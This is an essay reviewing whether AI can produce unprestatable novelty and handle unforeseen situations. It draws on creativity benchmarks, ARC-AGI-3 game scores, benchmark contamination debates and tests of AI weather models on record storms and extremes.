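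### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

In *Artificial intelligence*, published in *Frontiers in Physics* in July 2026, Roli and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They say the models' output is unpredictable, up to a point, but not "unprestatable", meaning that the possible outputs can be listed in advance.

For example, nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but anyone can list the six possible results. Suppose two children invent a game in which they flick dice across a table, and a die that stops with one edge hanging over the side scores double. An overhanging die is a new kind of result rather than a seventh face, and it didn't count as a result until the children made up the rule.

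Roli and colleagues in effect treat today's AI systems like a die, whose possible outcomes can all be listed in advance. Their examples of what cannot be listed this way are the evolution of the biosphere and some human art, where the set of possibilities itself changes in ways that nobody can predict. They conclude that this distinction helps people decide which tasks suit AI.

But a language model asked to invent a dice game will write rules that may never have existed before. Anyone who calls the children's game unprestatable but the model's game only unpredictable has to say that the model's game was somehow in its possibility space all along.

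### Endless lists and all possible texts

The phrase "cannot be listed" can mean that nobody could finish writing the list, or that no rule generates everything on it. Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, but a two-line program can print them in order and will eventually reach any given number. Another short program can print every possible text, starting with the shortest. An algorithm can therefore handle an endless set that nobody has listed. Roli and colleagues know this, since they count an endless supply of LEGO bricks as algorithmic. They need the stronger claim that no rule generates all the uses of an engine block.

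Roli and colleagues' evidence is that one use of an object doesn't follow from another, as cracking coconuts doesn't follow from holding down paper. But a program can start from the block's weight, shape and hardness instead, as engineering software does, and calculate what happens when a coconut hits a corner. Roli and colleagues agree that a planning program could find this use if it had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say this wouldn't count as discovering anything new, because the premises already implied it.

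By that standard, nothing a program does could be new, so experiments could not count against the claim. It is also hard to apply the standard only to machines. If a crow's behaviour follows from its nerve cells and its surroundings, then its discovery that a stick can reach food was implicit in them too. Kauffman can avoid this conclusion if living things have properties that physics cannot account for even in principle. *Emergence and Constraints* interprets him this way, as a believer in strong emergence, the view that some properties of a whole depend on its parts but cannot be reduced to them. Philosophers disagree about strong emergence, and the screwdriver example doesn't establish it.

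Language models raise a further problem for the argument. They write by repeatedly choosing from a fixed set of words and word fragments, giving each some probability, however small. In principle, they can therefore produce any text those fragments can spell, including a correct description of a use nobody has thought of. Kauffman and Roli object that future uses have no names yet, so nobody knows which symbols to include. But people usually make new names out of old letters. For example, a scribe in 1265 could have written "short circuit", although he had no reason to.

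Kauffman and Roli take a better reply from Montévil. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel that holds every possible book of 410 pages. Each book has about 1.3 million characters drawn from a set of 25 symbols, so the number of books has more than 1.8 million digits. Somewhere in the library there is a correct account of every use that anyone will ever find for a screwdriver, but it is of no help, because only a reader with some experience of the world can distinguish it from the false accounts and the gibberish.

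This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is enough for the right text to be available. But a language model differs from the library because training makes some texts far more probable than others. Only experiments can show whether the texts it is likely to produce include good uses that nobody foresaw.

Two other papers look for novelty in how the models run. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the adjacent possible to the choice of the next word, because each choice changes which continuations are likely. The set of possible texts stays the same, however, so this is not an expansion in Kauffman's sense. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* points out that a network can amplify small numerical errors in the hardware, which makes a model's behaviour unrepeatable, and suggests that this might be a basis for real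 novelty. But noise by itself only makes the choice among existing possibilities less predictable, and Roli and colleagues already accept that AI is unpredictable.

### Whether the physical possibilities are fixed

The game the children invent breaks no law of physics. The overhanging die was always a possible arrangement of matter, so one could say that the possibility space stayed the same and only people's descriptions of it changed.

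Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar objection, that evolution is a path through an enormous but fixed space. They reply that someone would have to identify the right variables for describing the whole universe. They add that biologists often explain a part by its role in the whole. Hearts exist because pumping blood keeps animals alive, and someone who had never come across a heart couldn't learn this from a list of particle positions. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) goes further and defends assembly theory, which holds that the limits of what is physically possible expand as more complex objects come to exist.

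*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) assumes that the physical space is fixed and asks whether future descriptions could still be impossible to state in advance. A large-scale description groups physical states and ignores the differences within each group. "Overhanging", for example, groups all the arrangements of atoms in which the die sticks out over the edge. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. As long as the number of states is finite, a computer could in principle list every grouping, so none is strictly unprestatable. In practice, the list may be far too long for any computer.

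If there are infinitely many states, no rule can generate all the groupings. Palessandro warns that this proves little about nature, because nearly all of those groupings have no physical meaning.

Palessandro's second result is more of a problem for the critics of AI. It can be illustrated with an endless row of hidden switches and one visible lamp. At each step, a computer either picks a switch, whose setting the lamp copies, or leaves the lamp off. To predict the lamp, one needs to know the settings of only the switches that the computer will pick. The computer runs every possible program side by side, a little at a time, and picks switch 5,000 only if program 5,000 stops. Switch 5,000 will therefore matter if and only if program 5,000 stops. By the halting problem, no method can determine for every switch whether it will ever matter.

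This system is entirely algorithmic, and anyone can calculate what it does at a given step. Yet no method can determine in advance, for every switch, whether it will be needed to describe the system's future. Roli and colleagues could reply that all the switches were listed from the start, so the example is about unpredictability. Palessandro agrees that they were listed, and calls the system "formally pre-statable but dynamically unprestatable".

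The example needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Palessandro shows that both obstacles disappear in principle for any finite system that follows fixed rules, though the calculation may be infeasible in practice. The same would be true of a brain with finitely many states that followed such rules. To distinguish brains from computers, Kauffman and his co-authors would have to show that brains have infinitely many states or don't follow fixed rules, and a growing list of uses for screwdrivers doesn't show either.

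### Tests of unusual uses

Psychologists measure one kind of creativity with the alternative uses test, which asks for original uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Several groups have given the test to language models.

In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared 481 people's sets of uses for a brick or a knife with 481 sets from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used software to place answers with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each answer lay from the common clusters and how poorly it fitted any single cluster. Most uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down. Grinding up the brick to make dye is far from both, and stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between them.

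On average, the human answers scored higher by 1.3 standardised units, a large gap. Pooling many models didn't close it. Moon and colleagues found a gap of 1.5 when they compared 240 people's uses for a brick with answers from 66 models. People who worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork also came up with a narrower range of uses than people who worked alone.

Some of the extra human answers were good uses that the models had missed. Moon and colleagues found that human raters judged human answers far from GPT-5-mini's to be about as original as those close to them. When the comparison was with 66 models, the raters judged the far answers slightly more original. This gives the critics some support, but the experiment compares many people, each with a different life, with one model run repeatedly or with models that learned from similar text. It doesn't show that a typical person is more inventive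 than a typical model.

Models are also becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) asked 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, to suggest uses for ten objects. They compared answers from rival providers' models of about the same age and scored the difference in meaning, with 0 for no measured difference. The average fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On 100 other open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative at such tasks, but this measure alone can't show that, because two models can both become more creative while their answers become more similar.

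*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared 201 people with 80 models on the alternative uses test and four other tasks, such as designing things and completing metaphors. Software scored the answers for novelty and diversity. The best person did better than the best model, although the leading models came close. This comparison slightly favours the people, since there were more of them, and it doesn't cover models released since.

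Beaty and colleagues also found that telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by 1.40 standardised units. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34. Some of the models' conventional answers may therefore reflect what people ask for rather than the limit of what the models can produce.

Improvised-tool problems are closer to the engine block, because the answer has to work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains about 14,000 of them. Each problem describes a situation and the objects at hand, including the shape, material and condition of every part. The model has to choose an object and the part of it that will do the job, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of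 the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62% and 26%. Models did better when the solution was a more common kind of use.

These scores are weaker evidence for the critics than they look, because GPT-5.2 wrote the answer key. It divided 3,816 objects into 26,238 parts, listed about 157,000 uses for them, and helped construct each problem backwards from one of those uses. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the finished problems, it chose the listed object and part only 18% of the time. Inventing a problem for a known solution may be much easier than solving one, or other parts may often have worked equally well, even though a language model had checked for better alternatives. Either way, every right answer was on a list before the test began, so the test cannot measure whether a model can find a use that nobody could have listed.

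Qian and colleagues also tried to help a model by telling it how to look for affordances. They took 100 problems from MacGyver, a 2024 collection of everyday emergencies. One is to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaking goggles and long tongs. GPT-4.1-mini answered first without guidance, then with instructions to go through each tool's parts, properties and possible uses. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and the average mark for feasibility rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a similar test with the same two models, and correctness also improved only slightly. This fits Jaeger's view that noticing what matters is harder than following a procedure, but results from one small model are weak evidence about algorithms in general.

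According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), people did better than language models in some earlier studies and worse in others. The paper calls the usual comparison between "humans" and "machines" oversimplified and separates more creative people from less creative ones. A model can do better than one of these groups and worse than the other, so the result depends partly on which people take part.

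## Acting well in situations no one anticipated

Even if nobody can list every use of an engine block, a machine might still act sensibly when an unlisted situation comes up. Lehman and colleagues think machine learning mostly leaves this ability to chance.

### Risk and uncertainty

An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate from past fires how many will. Frank Knight called this risk. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the chances, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed.

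Lehman and colleagues focus mainly on the extreme case, events that nobody has thought of. They quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could give a probability for its invention, because anyone who could describe the wheel well enough to do so would have just invented it.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He wrote in 1976 that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Many Bayesians, who regard a probability as a degree of belief, agree. Someone who will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if a new business survives is acting as if its chance of survival were 20%. If a person's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer them a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

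People don't always behave as Friedman suggests. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think more than 30 are black. They seem to be avoiding unknown odds, though a Bayesian can reply that this is a mistake.

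Having a good probability estimate matters more for coping with the unexpected than being able to name one. A person can offer 20 cents for the ticket without knowing anything about the business. So Friedman could be right about how to describe choices, and Knight could also be right that some of the probabilities have no basis.

Ordinary probability can justify caution in the earlier example of a program that meets an unknown but safe-looking mushroom. Lehman and colleagues warn that having the program estimate its own confidence may not help, since small differences between mushrooms can matter a great deal. But a forager who allows for unknown species that resemble edible ones can refuse the mushroom on Bayesian grounds. If death is 10,000 times as bad as a meal is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of fatal poisoning is enough reason not to eat it.

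So the example is a good argument against trusting a closed list, but a weak one against using probabilities. The problem is harder when refusing isn't an option. Someone in a burning building has to act, and knowing that the situation is unfamiliar doesn't help them decide how.

Some precautions work for many surprises at once. An aeroplane with spare fuel can wait out a storm or fly to another airport, and the fuel is just as useful if nobody anticipated the cause of the delay. Lehman and colleagues take this as evidence that some ways of acting are less fragile than others even when nobody can calculate the odds.

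### What reinforcement learning assumes

Lehman and colleagues concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest average value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

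Each R is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward at step 1,001 counts for about 0.004% of what it would at step 1, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid a disaster that far away.

The usual setup also assumes that the agent will work in the same kind of surroundings it trained in, and that each training episode is separate from the next. A robot might finish a task slightly faster by straining its motors. If every episode starts with a fresh robot, the wear never affects later episodes, but a real robot has to do its later tasks with worn motors.

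Training also usually measures one agent's performance, but a company may then release thousands of copies with the same weakness. Hundreds of driverless cars could fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Waymo's backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut was a milder case.

More training can make an agent more fragile. Suppose an agent learns to plan cheap flights in a simulator where no airport closes. It will learn to carry no spare fuel, because fuel is heavy and the simulated flights never need extra. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models that assumed risky borrowers would not all default together.

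Researchers have tried to fix this by adding noise to what an agent observes, or by training it for the worst case. But a person still has to choose which things vary and by how much. Training an agent with noisy camera images, for example, does little to prepare it for a new kind of vehicle on the road.

Meta-learning instead trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn. Suppose an agent practises on 10,000 mazes, some with locked doors and some with moving walls. When it enters a new maze from the same source, its best strategy is to work out which kind of maze it is in and use a method it has already practised, so it never needs to learn anything of a new kind. Meta-learning still relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but applies it to tasks instead of situations, and someone still has to choose the tasks.

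This is a good argument that the training doesn't require a general ability to learn, but it doesn't show that the ability won't develop anyway. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which Lehman and colleagues describe as a form of meta-learning that emerged from ordinary training. They also call the failures of current models a moving target. One failure they mentioned in January 2025 was on ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to require skills that training data barely cover, though they noted that models had recently begun to do better.

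### How evolution prepares for surprises

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". People collect as many situations as they can, try to imagine more, train one policy on all of them and release it. Evolution uses what they call "diversify-and-filter", which keeps producing different ways of living and lets events remove the ones that fail. They attribute its success to four things:

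1. There is no time limit on the test. A lineage can do well for millions of years and still die out when conditions change.
2. Life keeps diversifying, and each new way of living is in effect a bet about the future.
3. Organisms create problems for one another. When trees grow taller, for example, the animals that eat their leaves face a new situation.
4. Nothing about the design is fixed. Evolution can change the body, the brain and the way the brain learns.

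Their favourite example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread rapidly and clogged water pipes, although it had not evolved in those lakes.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well evolution handles surprises, because people notice the species that take over a lake and overlook the ones that die in a ship's ballast tank. Even trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years, went extinct. Life as a whole survives surprises best, but most of the variants it produces die out. A hospital can't choose a program that sets drug doses by releasing a thousand versions and discarding the ones that fail, because the failures would kill patients.

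Developers could do the filtering in a simulation instead, but they would have to anticipate what to include. Lehman and colleagues accept that this limitation applies to one of their own suggestions, having language models invent unusual training situations. Another suggestion, which is closer to evolution, is to give competing models text in the order people wrote it, so that each has to deal with cultural changes as they come, and discard the models that do badly. Even this would select only models that coped with past surprises, and the next one may be different.

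Lehman and colleagues' argument is a research proposal, because they think the gap can be closed and that nothing in principle stops machine learning from using diversify-and-filter. They don't insist on copying biology, and suggest that new reinforcement learning methods might close the gap instead.

### Driving on the other side of the road

Lehman and colleagues wrote that it would be "exceedingly ambitious" to train a driving system only in the United States and have it drive in Britain without further training. American tourists regularly drive in Britain without retraining.

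Driverless-car companies have crossed the Atlantic in both directions, but with preparation. Wayve, a London company that developed its software mainly on British roads, began testing in San Francisco in 2024. The next year, it reported that about 500 hours of American driving data had raised performance there to roughly the British level. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would bring its American service to London, beginning with human specialists behind the wheel. Neither is the immediate transfer that Lehman and colleagues described. Still, someone who drives an hour a day would take about 16 months to drive 500 hours, so Wayve's software adapted fairly quickly.

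The example is also a weak test of Knightian uncertainty. Driving in Britain is a large distribution shift, but it is well known that the British drive on the left, and a tourist can prepare for it on the plane.

### Games that change without warning

A fairer test would make a change that the agent has no reason to expect. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose doing this with games. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game, or a backgammon player might suddenly have to play draughts with the remaining pieces. In a game of Knightian uncertainty, as they define it, the player doesn't know which games are possible, and the rules, the rewards, the available actions and what the player can observe may all change abruptly at any point.

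They suggest two levels of difficulty. An agent trained on ordinary chess would first face variants, such as chess with a shuffled starting position. It would then have to play a different game, such as poker, after only five to ten demonstration games. It would have no simulator for trying out moves.

Samothrakis and colleagues ran a simpler test instead of this one. Two standard methods learned a curve from data with a gap in the middle. On new points from the familiar regions, their average squared error was about 0.01. Both did much worse inside the gap, where the error was 0.42 for one method and 0.29 for the other, although a person could probably have filled in the pattern by eye.

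The proposed games have since become less suitable, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, poker and backgammon. Only the timing of a switch between them would be unexpected. Testing a language model this way would require games that nobody has written about.

Other researchers had already changed games without warning. DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme called SAIL-ON in 2019 to develop AI that could handle new conditions in an open world. As part of that work, Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues had a program balance a pole on a moving cart. When the pole didn't move as the program's model of the physics predicted, the program searched for a change to the model that would explain the difference. It adapted quickly to some changes, but its designers had specified which parts of the model it could alter.

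*NovPhy*, a 2023 benchmark based on the video game Angry Birds, applied eight kinds of novelty to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. People did far better than the AI programs tested. Some programs that played the normal game well did much worse when the game changed, and those that adapted usually took longer than people. These results supported the critics at the time, but the programs were much more specialised than today's language models.

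### The case against benchmarks

Since then, language models have scored higher and higher on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such scores are poor evidence that a model can cope with anything new.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests check the fix. The best models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The same audit also found models reproducing reference solutions.

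A model that has memorised a solution scores too high, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. So although the audit shows that the test was bad, it's not obvious how much better or worse the models were than their scores.

SWE-bench Pro, a replacement, includes private code that models are unlikely to have trained on. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in 2025, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination (test material in the training data) explains only part of the difference.

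In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong answer from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing text, which suggests they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

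Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a school is judged by exam results, teachers may spend their time on exam technique, and results can rise without pupils learning more.

They predict that machines will fail renewed, held-out tests that avoid this problem because, they argue, machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. They add that the data should be non-ergodic and that the tests should be hard to optimise for.

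The prediction that AI will not act well in situations no one anticipated is already false if taken literally. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards and types out the order has almost certainly produced a new sequence, since there are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A language model can still find the card that comes after the seven of clubs. The prediction is interesting only if the new situation also requires a new way of solving the problem.

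Landgrebe and Smith are also confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliable performance under continued change without the test itself becoming a target. If they are right, no machine could pass their test in a way they would have to accept. Their prediction is useful only if they would count a good score on a hidden, unfamiliar test as evidence against it.

### Games without instructions

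ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles, comes fairly close to such a test. It consists of simple turn-based video games with no instructions, so a player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as a test of adapting to "unknown unknowns". The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with how many people take, so a system that eventually succeeds by trying everything scores badly.

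About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people were able to solve all of them. AI models were hopeless at first. The best score in March 2026 was 0.50%, as reported in Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by the foundation that runs the test, newer models did no better. Then the scores rose very quickly:

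| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard figures for November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given 79% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

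In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from these two features for GPT-5.6 Sol.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers general features of this kind fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He rules out software that contains knowledge about the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Allowing the general features seems reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapted one is arguably closer to the human test.

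ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's play with people's. On 96% of levels in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here because it thought AI would need much more exploration. But the AI was far more expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

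In its notes, the model invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. In a separate trial, it could also write and run code. In one game, which nobody had explained to it, the model had to get through a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find a path, then added rules for fighting and for the guards' patrols. It compared the program's predictions with what happened on the screen and corrected the program when they were wrong.

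### How new the hidden games are

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, according to the blogger ddxgz. Some are public, some are semi-private and the rest are fully private. The scores from May and September come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize says the hidden games prevent players from succeeding by memorising.

A developer could still prepare a model for the hidden games without having it memorise them, because they share a format with the public games and rely on the same basic ideas, such as objects and space. The developer could create thousands of similar games and train the model on them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that this happened with earlier ARC tests, as training data grew to target them directly. This is the meta-learning problem again, because each new game belongs to a family the model has already trained on.

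Some results support that worry. ARC Prize's *Results* show that Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 90.2% and 10.05% on the same two tests. A high score on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee a high score on the next kind, and today's best models could likewise score poorly on a future test.

A leak of the hidden games to a large AI company would not easily explain all the progress. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and Faisal reports that all the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

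Landgrebe and Smith's paper appeared in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra's results, but doesn't discuss ARC-AGI-3. They could object that the set of games has stayed the same since March, and that the games are not non-ergodic systems in their sense. The second objection is stronger. ARC Prize agrees that the rules are deterministic and that both rules and goals are closed-ended, unlike those of the real world. A designer had listed every way to win, though the player never saw the list. The games also contain no other people who change their behaviour in response to the player, and a mistake wastes a few moves but can't kill anyone.

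But they argued that machines would fail because machines can't cope with what is absent from their training material. As far as anyone knows, the hidden games were absent from it, and the best models now play them more efficiently than most people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't act well in any new situation. They could still claim, more narrowly, that success in small worlds with hidden rules may not carry over to large ones where the rules and goals keep changing.

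Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. These failures may not have been caused by novelty, since models can also do familiar jobs badly. To test whether novelty was the cause, researchers would have to give the same models routine and unprecedented tasks of equal difficulty. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing one detail of a task that an agent could already solve.

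## Foreseeing new events: what forecasting tests show

An agent can often deal with a surprise once it happens, but some responses, such as evacuating a coast, take days and so need a forecast. According to the foresight claim, AI cannot supply that forecast when the event is new. When the new event is an invention, part of this claim is true of every forecaster, human or machine.

### Predicting an invention

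The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on what people learn, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. He applied this argument to calculating machines as well as scientists. Kay and King make the same point in their remark about the wheel.

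The argument rules out only forecasts detailed enough to build an invention from, so forecasters can still predict rates, dates and broad kinds of invention. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them. A health ministry can give the probability that a vaccine will arrive by a certain date without knowing its formula, and can order freezers in the meantime. People described flying machines centuries before anyone could build one.

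By Popper's argument, a machine could predict an invention in detail only if it made the invention first, so this part of the foresight claim depends on whether AI can originate anything. The argument doesn't apply to events such as storms, which happen whether or not anyone discovers something.

### Storms missing from the training data

Researchers can run controlled tests of weather forecasting because they know the physics and can delete particular storms from the records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past states of the global atmosphere. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

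Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. To check whether any failure came from having less data, they trained another version on a set of the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

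The researchers then tested the models on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the versions trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa, the Category 5 threshold in these data. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. When they started this version from a storm that had already intensified past 988 hPa, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

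This is good evidence for the critics, and the failure is dangerous because people relying on the forecast would expect a moderate storm. The same version did as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so its usual scores did not reveal the failure, as one would expect from the theory of distribution shift.

But when Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, the model applied what it had learned in the other. It forecast that every test storm in the basin without strong storms in its training data would intensify, and many of the forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the model trained on the full dataset.

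The model's forecasting skill didn't carry over from one kind of storm to another. All versions of the model had trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water. So the model needed examples that were both strong enough and driven by the same mechanism, though they could come from the other side of the world.

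This may explain how AI forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours across a 100-kilometre square around the city. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

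Many similar storms had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms "translocation". Extrapolation would instead mean learning from weaker storms near Dubai, and they found no evidence of it. Their evidence for translocation is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining these larger models from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much.

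The Dubai storm was new only to Dubai, as the critics can point out, but many disasters are new only to the people they happen to, and a forecast is just as useful to them. An event stronger than any earlier one of its kind anywhere is harder to forecast. One possible remedy is to simulate the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a computer model until it took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The pressure in the altered storm fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, although someone first has to decide what kind of storm is missing.

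### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land into a grid and identified every time in 2020 that a grid cell broke its own record for that month, set between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave often produced many of the heat records.

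They compared GraphCast, FuXi and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly better at forecasting weather as a whole, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

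A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that the AI models in this comparison were trained to forecast an average, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so a model trained to minimise that error will not forecast a record. If the temperature reaches 42°C, the forecast is three degrees too low, even though it correctly gave the average.

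Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection that looking only at days when a record fell favours a model that forecasts too many records. They also compared the models on occasions when the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES still did best. But according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule, and AI models usually rank higher when false alarms count for more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies a common statistical correction to make the models' forecasts comparable. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi give the most information about extremes in most settings, and the ranking changes little for records.

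A more direct test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues thought AI ensembles would probably have the same trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found otherwise for heat in 2022. They compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both in its original form and after a standard statistical correction.

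The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Typical error of the average forecast on records | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C | – |
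| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C | 24% |

The ranges cover different lead times, and the last three rows share one error range. The statistical correction removes most of the AI models' advantage on the first two measures, but they still lead on the Brier score, which also penalises false alarms.

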